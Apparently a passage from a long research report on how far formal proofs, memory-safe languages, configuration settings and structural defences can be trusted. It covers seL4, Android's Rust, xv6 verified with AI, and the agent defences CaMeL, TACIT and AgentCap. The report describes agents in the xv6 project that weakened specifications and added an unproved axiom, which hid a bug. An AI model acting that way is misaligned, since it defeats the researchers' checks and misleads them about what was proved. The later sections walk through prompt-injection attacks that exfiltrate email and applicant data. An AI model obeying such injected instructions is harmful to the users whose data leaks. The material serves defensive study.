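### What the seL4 proof assumes

The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the 1,200 lines of boot code and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work removed some of these assumptions and added new theorems. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a proof that the compiled program matches the C code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. It also describes proofs that the kernel enforces its access rules and can keep information from flowing between programs. By then the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the total at well over a million. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*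 has since announced a finished confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists other assumptions, including the boot code and about 340 lines of Arm assembly. It also lists devices that write directly to memory, as many network cards do. Such a device could overwrite the kernel, so a system must either do without it or have a verified driver for it. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, in which one program learns a secret from how long something takes. Heiser adds that the proofs apply only to a single core and that faulty or manipulated hardware can invalidate them.

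The security theorems also depend on how the system is configured. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that isolated components keep their data intact only if they are not given write access to each other. The system's designer chooses which components start with which capabilities, so seL4, like Hydra, supplies a mechanism and leaves the policy to the designer. In some configurations, a verified program reads the designer's description at start-up and sets up the access it describes, but the kernel would enforce a mistaken description just as reliably as a correct one.

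The seL4 Foundation reports no functional-correctness defects in the kernel's verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware. In 2026, version 17.0.0 fixed security problems in unverified configurations and in code outside the scope of the proofs, several of which Anthropic had reported.

### Memory safety in Android

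Few systems have a proof like seL4's, but some programming languages guarantee a weaker property, memory safety, for every program their compilers accept. A memory-safe program cannot read or write memory it is not allowed to use, such as the area past the end of a buffer or a block it has already freed. C and C++ leave this to the programmer. Rust's compiler rejects code that could break memory safety, and adds a run-time check where it cannot decide in advance, such as when a program calculates a position in a list.

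The best measurements of what this achieves come from the Android operating system, where Google introduced Rust alongside C and C++ and counted the flaws in each. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 by Google's count (The Hacker News, 2025), so the smaller share is not only due to other flaws becoming more common.

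Rust may not explain all of that decline, because over the same period Google's developers wrote less new C++, and Google used static analysis, sandboxing and a memory allocator hardened against attacks. The density of flaws in each language is better evidence of Rust's effect. Google found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. Google (2022) had reported a density similar to that historical figure for many C and C++ components, and no memory-safety flaws in its Rust code up to then.

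One flaw is a small sample, but if flaws occur independently, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true rate is about 1.1 per million lines, still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. People have also had longer to find flaws in the older code, so the real ratio may be smaller, but differences in age and scrutiny are unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

The single flaw was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where programmers can do things the compiler does not check, such as controlling hardware, and can therefore break memory safety. A programmer restricted to safe Rust can break it only if the compiler or someone else's unsafe code is faulty. Google fixed the flaw before release, and Android's hardened allocator would have prevented attackers from exploiting it. The allocator puts inaccessible pages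 around large blocks of memory, so a program that runs past the end of a block crashes.

Memory safety also does not prevent other kinds of flaws, which made up more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025. For example, Rust's compiler accepts a program that fails to check a user's permission.

### Where proofs fail

All these guarantees have the form "if these assumptions hold, no reachable state is unsafe." In the earlier notation, R(θ) lies inside S. But a proof is about a mathematical model of the system and a written specification, so the full claim needs three links, where ⊆ means "lies inside":

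```
states the real system can reach
    ⊆  states the model can reach
    ⊆  states the specification allows
    ⊆  states the owner considers safe
```

The theorem establishes only the middle link. The first link is between the model and a physical machine, and the last is between the specification and what people expect of the system. Heiser points out that these expectations are informal, so nobody can prove that a specification meets all of them. Proving particular properties of the specification, as the seL4 team did for its access rules, narrows this gap.

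All three links can break in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs when they examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs.

Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. Chapar's algorithms were designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can deliver the same packet twice. If a server received an old update again, it could overwrite newer data. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not mark these characters when they appeared inside a client's data, so a client could hide a second command in the first. In both cases, the real system could reach states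 that the model excluded.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. The code filtered out duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, so even experts may disagree about what a specification should require.

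The other three bugs were in the verification tools. One was in the tool that managed IronFleet's proofs. When the prover crashed, this tool failed to detect the crash message and reported that every program had passed, even one that asserted a falsehood.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols that coordinate the servers. In four unverified systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the verified systems were small research prototypes, and three are too few for a precise estimate. But the pattern matches seL4's record, and IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting layer. Proofs seem to work well for what they cover, so testers should concentrate on the specifications, tools and interfaces around them. Fonseca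 and colleagues built tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Proofs written with AI

Most software has no proofs because they take too much work. Heiser writes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. AI is now reducing that work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combines trained language models with conventional proof tools and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code do better than systems specialised for proofs, even when they are given a whole lemma and left to prove it however they like.

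*Specula* (2026) describes a cheaper but weaker method. AI writes a formal model of existing code, and a program called a model checker searches the model's states for violations. Across 48 systems, the median check took 3.69 hours and cost $57. Such a search can find serious bugs, but it generally covers only limited cases, such as a small number of servers, whereas a proof can cover all cases.

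The largest result so far is a proof of an entire existing kernel, xv6, a Unix-like teaching system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified it using Claude Code in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. Their proof covers much that seL4's proof omits, including boot and assembly code, multiple cores and a disk that writes directly to memory. It applies to the compiled kernel, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. It also covers several user programs. For example, if someone types `echo hello world`, the theorem allows only the reply `hello world` or one of a few specified errors.

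The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus the rental of cloud machines. Even if both researchers worked full time, that is less than seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the original seL4 proof. The comparison is somewhat unfair to seL4, whose team had fewer earlier tools and methods to build on. The xv6 theorems also do not cover secrecy between programs or guarantee that the system will ever respond. The researchers still did a great deal of the thinking, typing about 160,000 words of prompts and supplying many of the abstractions because the agents were bad at inventing them.

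AI also makes proofs easier to maintain. Any change to xv6's source code can move addresses throughout the compiled kernel and break the proofs that mention them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proofs for 26 new versions of the code, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time.

The theorem did not prove that the model matched the machine, and tests against an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor found 35 differences. For instance, the model's disk carried out requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. The processor model, which came from the organisation responsible for the RISC-V standard, also had a bug that let one core accidentally restore another core's access to memory just after the kernel had withdrawn that access.

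Agents sometimes made a proof easier by changing what they had to prove. Some weakened the specifications. One agent changed the kernel and added an unproved axiom, which hid a bug the agent had not noticed. The researchers reduced such problems by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files, so that agents knew which files not to change. The proof checker also catches many errors in internal specifications, because the proof of the final theorem then fails.

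The checker cannot determine whether the final theorem is the right one. A person has to read its statement, which depends on 4,627 lines of the researchers' own definitions and about 21,000 lines of the processor model. At one stage, the crash-recovery theorem assumed that the computer always started with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it did not cover files that a crash might damage. The agents had recorded this assumption in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. The researchers found out when they asked an agent to archive the finished projects and it replied that this one was not finished.

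## How often do adjustable security settings go wrong?

Even a system with a verified kernel can fail because someone chose the wrong settings. Here, a misconfiguration means a setting whose value defeats the protection its owner intended. Most of the careful early studies used the word more broadly and looked at settings that stopped a service from working, because outages leave records, while a system with a wrong security setting can keep running normally.

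### Outages and support calls

*Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) examines the failure records of three large internet services: a portal, a content-hosting company and a service whose users mostly read data. It attributes each outage to the first component that failed, counting human operators as a component. Over periods of three to twelve months, the services had 138 failures that users could notice. Operator error was the largest cause at two of the services, while network problems caused 76% of the failures at the third. Configuration errors made up more than half of the operator errors behind these outages at every service, and nearly all of them at one.

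Hardware and software faults outnumbered operator errors among component failures, but most of those faults never reached a user. At the portal, 296 component failures led to only 40 outages. A spare machine can take over when a disk dies, but an operator often edits a file that controls the whole service, so a mistake in that file affects the spare machines too. A shared allowlist for AI agents has the same weakness. Oppenheimer and colleagues left out break-ins, however, because the three services recorded them inconsistently.

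*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 real misconfigurations, 309 from customers of a commercial storage system and 237 from four open-source programs, including the MySQL database and the Apache web server. Wrong parameter values accounted for 70.0% to 85.5% of the cases, depending on the system. Most of the others came from incompatible or badly combined components.

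Between 38.1% and 53.7% of the parameter mistakes broke a clear rule, such as the required format, so a simple checking program could have caught them. The remaining values were legal but wrong. Such values are probably a bigger problem in security settings, since an allowlist entry that is far too broad is still valid. A checker can reject a misspelt hostname, but not a correctly spelt github.com that the owner never meant to permit.

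All 546 cases were misconfigurations, so they show how settings fail but not how often. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) reports that configuration problems made up 27% of technical support cases at a major US storage company. That figure covers only customers who asked for help, so it does not give the chance that a given customer has a wrong setting.

Many settings seem to serve almost nobody. *Too Many Knobs* (Wilson, 2016) discusses a 2015 study by Tianyin Xu and colleagues of the settings used by thousands of customers of a commercial storage system and hundreds of users of two open-source systems. Only 6.1% to 16.7% of the parameters, depending on the system, had been set by a majority of users. In one system, 54.1% of the parameters had been set by hardly any users. Xu and colleagues estimated that the storage company could remove 51.9% of its parameters, and simplify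 19.7% of the rest, with little effect on existing users. Removing a parameter makes the set Θ(A), defined earlier, smaller, so fewer settings could turn out to be unsafe.

### Firewall rules

Firewalls are closer to the limits people put on agents, since a firewall's settings are themselves a security control. In *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2010) examined rule sets from corporate Check Point and Cisco firewalls, repeating a smaller survey from 2004. The firewalls were still poorly configured. Those with more complex rules had more errors, and 75% of the most complex had at least 20. Of all the firewalls in the sample, 42% let Microsoft network services in from outside, which exposed the networks behind them to internet worms.

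The samples were small. Wool warned that the 37 rule sets in the 2004 survey were not a random sample and that companies had installed hundreds of thousands of such firewalls. flyingpenguin's blog post *Firewall Rule Complexity Studies* objects that the later survey covered only 80 firewalls from unidentified organisations, and that Wool's company, AlgoSec, sells a tool for analysing firewall rules. An "error" meant a departure from established guidelines, so some errors may have been deliberate choices by people who knew their network.

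These objections weaken the percentages most. The link with complexity appeared in both surveys and is unsurprising, although a longer rule set has more places for a mistake even if people write each rule just as carefully.

### OWASP's ranking and the figure of 100%

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes the best-known ranking of weaknesses in web applications. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks security misconfiguration second, up from fifth in 2021. Security companies and makers of testing tools contributed the test data behind the ranking, which covers more than 2.8 million applications. According to the introduction, 3.00% of the applications tested had at least one of 16 kinds of misconfiguration.

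myctrl.tools' *Security Misconfiguration*, which reproduces the detailed entry from OWASP's new edition, reports that 100% of the tested applications had some form of misconfiguration. That 100% is most likely the share of applications that testers checked, which an editor mistook for the share that failed. The 2021 entry, copied in *A05:2021*, states that 90% of applications "were tested for" misconfiguration, and the accompanying scores list a maximum coverage of 89.58%, where coverage means the share of applications that testers checked.

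The 3.00% may instead understate how many applications are misconfigured. A blog summary with the same title as OWASP's list, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), gives an average incidence of 3.74% and a maximum of 20.15% for the top category, broken access control. These look like statistics about separate kinds of weakness. If the 3.00% is also an average over 16 kinds, and testers checked every application for all of them, the share of applications with at least one misconfiguration could be anywhere from 3% to 48%. It would be 3% if the same applications had every weakness, and 48% if no application had more than one.

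The rise from fifth to second place is also weak evidence that misconfiguration has become more common. Its average incidence fell from 4.51% in 2021 to 3.00% in 2025, although OWASP changed the list of weaknesses and received data on different applications. The ranking also depends on how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much damage they can do. Cryptographic failures ranked fourth, even though their incidence of 3.80% was higher than that of misconfiguration.

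The category boundaries are partly a matter of taste. *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by the security company NVISO, calls the classification subjective and recounts that misconfiguration ranked last on the first list, disappeared in 2007 and returned in 2010. MITRE, which maintains the catalogue of weaknesses that OWASP uses, notes that OWASP's misconfiguration category includes entries too general to be recommended for this purpose. OWASP says misconfiguration has risen in the ranking because settings now control more of what software does. This explanation is plausible, but the ranking does not test it.

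### Breaches, assessments and a forecast

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 22,625 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, drawn from the records of almost a hundred contributors. Mistakes by insiders caused 1,750 of them, or about 8%. Misconfiguration was one of the three most common mistakes, along with sending data to the wrong person and losing data, so it caused only part of that 8%.

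Verizon uses "misconfiguration" narrowly, to mean putting a data store on the internet without suitable access controls. It classes a login with a stolen password as hacking, even when a stricter login setting would have stopped the attack, so settings matter in more breaches than its error category includes. Verizon also examined 157 techniques that attackers use to gain passwords or higher privileges inside a network. Changes to configuration would help against 33% of them, and tighter permissions, which are also adjustable, against about 65%. These percentages count every technique equally, although attackers use some far more than others.

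The share of breaches that Verizon attributes to mistakes has fallen from 25% in the 2024 edition to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors*, a chapter of the 2024 edition, describes a fivefold rise in such breaches in a single year and attributes it partly to contributors sharing more data. The later fall may also reflect changes in the data contributed, rather than people becoming more careful. An increase in ransomware breaches would also lower the share, even if the number of mistakes stayed the same.

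In October 2023, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a list of ten common misconfigurations, based on what their teams found when testing networks and responding to incidents. The list begins with default software configurations and includes poor separation of user and administrator privileges, weak multi-factor authentication and overly permissive access lists. It also includes slow patching and poor monitoring, which are failures of maintenance more than incorrect settings. The list can help administrators decide where to look, but it doesn't show how often each misconfiguration occurs.

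In 2019, Gartner, a research and consulting firm, predicted that 99% of cloud security failures through 2025 would be the customer's fault. This is often repeated as a claim that misconfiguration causes 99% of these failures. But Gartner did not count failures to arrive at the number, and a customer can also be at fault for losing a password or installing a program with a bug. Gartner had earlier predicted 95% through 2020, and neither forecast shows how often settings fail.

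### Why people get settings wrong

With enough settings, even a careful person will probably get one wrong. Suppose a system has n settings, and an administrator has the same small chance p of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. Then:

```
P(at least one wrong) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each setting has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is about 18% with 20 settings and 63% with 100. Real mistakes are not independent, and many wrong settings do no harm, so these figures are only a rough guide. They do explain how an administrator can get few settings wrong and still have many misconfigured systems.

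Settings also affect one another. Yin and colleagues found that 12.2% to 29.7% of parameter mistakes came from values that conflicted with each other. Between 21.7% and 57.3% of all the misconfigurations involved settings outside the program under study, some of them on a different computer. An administrator who checks each program's settings separately can miss these problems. In an early example, the Tymshare compiler's licence to write to its home directory was harmful only because the billing records were kept there too.

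Wool's measure of firewall complexity adds the number of rules, the number of network objects the rules refer to, and i(i − 1)/2, where i is the number of network interfaces on the firewall. The last term counts the pairs of interfaces between which traffic might pass. A firewall with 12 interfaces has 66 pairs. Wool recommends giving subnets their own firewalls instead of connecting more subnets to a central one. If the 12 networks are split evenly between two linked firewalls, each firewall has seven interfaces, including the link, for a total of 42 pairs. An administrator can also understand each firewall separately.

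Permissions can also form chains, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara. Each permission in a chain might look reasonable to whoever granted it. Verizon reports an analysis of such chains in organisations' networks. In 16% of the organisations, an attacker who started with an ordinary account had at least about an 80% chance of taking over a key administrator account or system.

As Saltzer and Schroeder warned, a mistake that lets too much through can go unnoticed. According to Verizon, outside security researchers discover most exposed data stores and then have to work out whose data it is. Nobody knows how often someone else has already copied the data. In 2026, AI agents reached external networks from misconfigured test environments, where a successful connection likewise would not normally trigger an error.

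Settings that were once correct can also become wrong as systems change. Oppenheimer and colleagues found that most operator errors happened during normal maintenance, when operators were adding or replacing hardware or installing software. A temporary exception may stay in place after the job is finished, or a new server may be given a rule written for an old one. Repairs can be slow. In Verizon's data on the cloud accounts of companies' suppliers, it took almost eight months for half of the weak passwords and permission misconfigurations to be gone.

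Responsibility is hard to keep clear when two parties share a control. A developer may leave the login off a database because the network team has a firewall, while the network team opens the port because it expects the database to require a password. Each choice is reasonable on its own. Cloud services divide the work by design, with the provider supplying the access controls and the customer deciding who gets access. Verizon found that only 23% of supplier organisations had fully fixed missing or badly secured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. Their customers cannot change those settings and may assume that someone has already fixed them.

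### What happens when a vendor changes the default

If most users leave most settings alone, the vendor's defaults determine how well those users are protected. Verizon's password figures fit this. Most systems now require complex passwords by default, and in the median organisation fewer than 1% of user accounts failed to comply. By contrast, 97% of the devices assessed failed a recommended check on how many wrong passwords are allowed before an account is locked, and 90% failed a check for passwords of at least 15 characters. Verizon explains that organisations often have to turn on such protections themselves, because vendors also want their software to be easy to use from the start.

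The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the default, because the recommended values are strict and some owners may have rejected them on purpose. Meeting the complexity requirement did not make every password safe. In the median organisation, 4% of accounts used a password that had already appeared in a breach, and about 6% shared a password with another account. A default can enforce a rule on almost everyone, but following the rule may not achieve what its designer wanted.

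Changes to default settings give better evidence because we can compare the same product before and after. Check Point changed several defaults in version 4.1 of its firewall, which should have prevented some common errors. The 2004 survey found fewer errors in later versions, but the larger 2010 survey found no such improvement. Customers still wrote their own rules after the defaults changed.

For years, the standard download of the MongoDB database accepted connections from any network and did not require a password. In January 2017, attackers wiped tens of thousands of exposed MongoDB databases and left ransom notes. Version 3.6, released later that year, accepted connections only from the same computer unless the owner changed the setting. Yet in July 2020, ZDNet reported that an attacker had left ransom notes on 22,900 MongoDB databases that had no password, about 47% of all MongoDB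 databases reachable online.

The new default may still have prevented many exposures, but nobody knows how many databases would have been open without it. It could not protect owners who kept an old version, and owners whose website ran on a different computer from the database had to change the setting to use the database at all. Changing it could leave the database exposed, because MongoDB still did not require a password unless the owner turned that on. Similarly, Amazon began blocking public access to new buckets in its S3 file storage by default in April 2023, but left existing ones as they were.

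### The missing totals

To learn how reliable a kind of limit is, one would need its rate of failure:

```
failure rate = failures ÷ (systems that rely on the limit × years in use)
```

Almost all the figures above give at most the numerator of a failure rate. Martin-Vegue explains the difficulty in an appendix to Verizon's report. An attack enters the data only if it succeeds, someone notices it, and a contributor hears about it in enough detail, so the share of breaches with a given cause is not an organisation's chance of suffering such a breach. Verizon does not claim that its breaches represent all breaches. Scans for AI agents and tool servers open to the internet have the opposite gap, because they find the exposed ones and miss those behind a firewall.

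Even a complete count of misconfigurations would not show whether structural limits are better than settings. Far more systems depend on settings, so settings would cause more failures even if both were equally reliable. Nobody keeps comparable counts for structural limits. Investigators who find a sandbox switched off can record a misconfiguration, but their forms have no entry for an invariant that a designer could have built and did not.

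Data on software vulnerabilities doesn't fill the gap, even though a bug can defeat a structural limit. In 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, leaving aside mistakes and misuse by insiders, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, but most of that software never had an invariant for a bug to break. The defect records of seL4 and of Android's Rust code come closer, since both cover code with a stated guarantee. But they count defects that developers found rather than breaches that owners suffered, and no one has data that would convert one into the other.

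## How have capabilities and proofs been built into AI agents?

An administrator can get every setting right and still depend on the model to follow instructions, because many of an agent's rules are sentences in its prompt. The model can break such a rule even if it is worded perfectly.

### Why a rule in a prompt is statistical

A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software running it picks one. An instruction such as "never cancel a flight that has already departed" makes the text of a forbidden cancellation less likely but still possible, as with the earlier "do not use the network". Always picking the most likely piece removes the randomness, but the model can still write a forbidden cancellation because the probabilities also depend on everything else it has read, and nobody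 can test every email or web page it might encounter.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) measured how often agents break rules in their prompts, counting only rules that a program could have checked. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, an agent using GPT-4o broke at least one rule in 52% of runs. With GPT-5 this fell to 20%, plus 10% of runs that the researchers could not classify. On 50 medical-records tasks in which a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent, GPT-5 broke a rule in 62% or 78% of runs, depending on which set of tools it had. A better model clearly helps, but even with a lower rate, an airline cannot be sure that the agent won't make a particular prohibited cancellation.

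Several research systems therefore let the model request whatever it likes and put the limit in ordinary software that handles the request.

### CaMeL and the program written in advance

In 2023 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that builds on this idea.

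Suppose a user asks CaMeL to email a summary of Tuesday's meeting notes to Bob, whose address is in the notes. The privileged model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
notes   = read_file("tuesday_notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise the notes", notes)
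send_email(to = address, body = summary)
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program. It fetches the notes and attaches tags that record where they came from and who may read them. The quarantined model extracts the address and writes the summary, and both results inherit the tags. (CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities, but a tag describes a piece of data and does not give anyone the right to use a resource.) Before sending the email, the interpreter calls a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". A sensible policy would allow the email only if the recipient may read the notes.

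Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward the user's whole inbox to an outside address. The privileged model never reads that line. The quarantined model reads it but has no tools, and no step in the program forwards an inbox. The attacker can still corrupt the data, for instance by making the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. Only the policy can then stop the program from emailing the attacker instead of Bob.

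The fixed program is the structural part of CaMeL. People who control only the data cannot add a tool call to it under any policy, although they may influence which branch runs if the program contains a choice. The user can add one, because the privileged model follows the user's request. The policies are configurable and can be set incorrectly. If the notes' list of readers omits Bob, CaMeL blocks an email that the user wanted. If the list allows anyone to read the notes, the attacker gets the summary. Even under a perfect policy, the attacker's line can make the summary false, and Bob then receives false information from the user's account.

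CaMeL's policies also check one call at a time, which makes some rules hard to write. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. Before any tool runs, the paper's extension to CaMeL turns the program into a diagram of its possible steps, and a model checker searches the diagram for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the path and can repair the program. The diagram simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe program.

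### What CaMeL costs

Writing the program in advance rules out some useful work. If a user says "do what Bob asks in his last email", the privileged model cannot write the steps, because it cannot read the email.

Researchers usually measure how much a defence reduces the number of tasks an agent completes on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work, with prompt injections hidden in the data. The first version of the CaMeL paper, from March 2025, reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. The revised version, from June 2025, reported 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

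Other researchers have measured a larger loss. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports the results of rerunning CaMeL's released code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, a rival design that lets the model choose its next step after seeing each result, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test setup, which may explain part of the gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes a similar agent tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks, also reports that some classes of task require softer defences.

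### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its guarantee does not extend to a group of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents with no policies enabled: an orchestrator that hands out work, an agent that reads a database, and an agent that sends messages. They asked the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants, and hid in the database an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

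The orchestrator and the database agent wrote the same programs as without the attack. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the data to the attacker. The messaging agent already had permission to send email, so the attacker didn't need it.

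Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents loses the system-wide guarantee if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's privileged model never sees. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the two channels. Although 0.2% is low, the Slack attack shows that the unsafe state is reachable, and an attacker who knows about the weakness can aim for it. The two channels reduce task success, though only modestly for the strongest models tested.

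### Scala programs that cannot leak

CaMeL tracks data while a program runs. A compiler can instead check the program beforehand and reject it if it might leak data. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces TACIT, a system in which the agent acts by writing Scala 3 programs. These programs use capabilities in the original sense, so a program needs a token for each file it writes to.

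Programming languages like Scala give every value a type, such as text or number, and the compiler rejects code that uses a value in a way its type does not allow. An experimental feature of Scala 3 adds to a function's type the capabilities that the function can use. TACIT relies on this to protect secret data. Files in a protected folder reach the program inside a wrapper, and the program can process the contents only with a function that uses no capabilities at all:

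```
val key = readClassified("key.txt")

key.map(k => k.length)         // accepted
key.map(k => report.write(k))  // rejected: uses the file "report"
```

The compiler rejects the last line before anything runs, because the function's type shows that it uses `report`. The length from the accepted line stays in a wrapper too. If the agent prints it, the user sees the number on a separate channel and the agent receives only asterisks. For work that requires understanding the text, such as writing a summary, the program can pass the wrapped contents to a second model that the owner trusts and that has no tools. The summary also comes back wrapped.

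The type checker can also limit how long a capability lasts. A program may receive access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep that access after the block ends. This removes the need for a switch to withdraw access, which the forwarder described earlier required.

A sandbox that let the agent both read the key and write the report would not prevent the leak in the example. Each step is permitted, and the harm comes from moving data between them.

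To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets. They ran 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, plus 11 tasks in which the user asked for secrets directly or under a false pretext. With the wrapper, neither of the two models tested revealed a secret in any of its 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Sonnet resisted all 120 injections even without the wrapper, so for that model the wrapper only made a difference against users' own requests for secrets. CaMeL doesn't protect against such requests, because it trusts what the user asks for.

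Task success did not fall in this test. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper and 83.3% without it. The unprotected agent scored lower partly because it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection. On a separate customer-service benchmark, agents that wrote Scala did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better than agents that called tools in the usual way. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, success dropped from 43.3% to 41.7%.

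AgentDojo allows a rough comparison with CaMeL. The figures show how often each system completed the user's task, and the ones for CaMeL come from its own paper:

| Tasks | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | 52.8% | 56.9% |
| Office work | 81.4% | 52.9% | 53.8% | 50.5% |
| Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% | 48.6% | 40.0% |
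| Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | 1.4% | 64.3% |

TACIT did clearly worse than CaMeL on office work and clearly better on travel, though Odersky and colleagues call the results comparable. The choice of model matters about as much as the choice of design. Each system let through one attack in 1,926 trials. TACIT's counted only on a technicality. The attacker wanted the agent to recommend a certain hotel, and the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's.

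TACIT's invariant is that an accepted program cannot use a capability it lacks or send wrapped data anywhere the agent can see, even if an attacker controls the agent's model. This guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, the library that supplies the wrappers and capabilities, the system that runs the code, and the trusted model. The owner still decides which folders hold secrets and which sites and commands the agent may use, and a secret outside the protected folders is not wrapped. If the agent may run an outside command, Scala's rules do not apply to what that command does. A program can also leak a little information through how long it runs. Most importantly, an injection can still direct the agent to do anything its capabilities allow, such as overwriting a report with nonsense.

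### AgentCap and permission for a single call

TACIT requires agents to write Scala, whereas *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) keeps ordinary tool calls and puts two checks between the agent and its tools. The agent proposes a call and states its purpose. A policy engine compares the proposal with a policy file and, if every condition holds, issues a signed token for that action. A gateway then verifies the token before passing the call to the tool.

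In a sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer. The agent must already have permission to check the balance. It must also give one of the listed purposes, which is weak protection because the model can claim any purpose. AgentCap records which values came from trusted sources, such as the user's request, and which came from untrusted text. Under the policy's most useful condition, the engine refuses if the recipient appears only in untrusted text. This addresses the confused deputy problem, since the agent's general right to make transfers is no longer enough to authorize a particular one.

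The same rule blocks some legitimate payments. If a user says "pay this invoice" and the account number appears only in the invoice, the engine blocks the payment. The policy writer can mark that field of the invoice as trusted, but then a forged invoice will also pass.

On AgentDojo, AgentCap cut the success rate of 949 attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark, the rate fell from 23.2% to 8.6% and from 12.0% to zero. Without an attack, agents using AgentCap had task completion rates 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points lower than unprotected agents. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test only once.

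The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o fall into three groups. Some only tried to make the agent say something, which a check on tools cannot prevent. Others changed an argument that the policy left unprotected, and the rest used a data field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The researchers finalized their policies before the tests, so GPT-5.4 presumably faced the same gaps but did not make the calls that would have exploited them. If so, the absence of successful attacks on GPT-5.4 depended partly on the model's behaviour, which is no more guaranteed than its compliance with a rule in a prompt.

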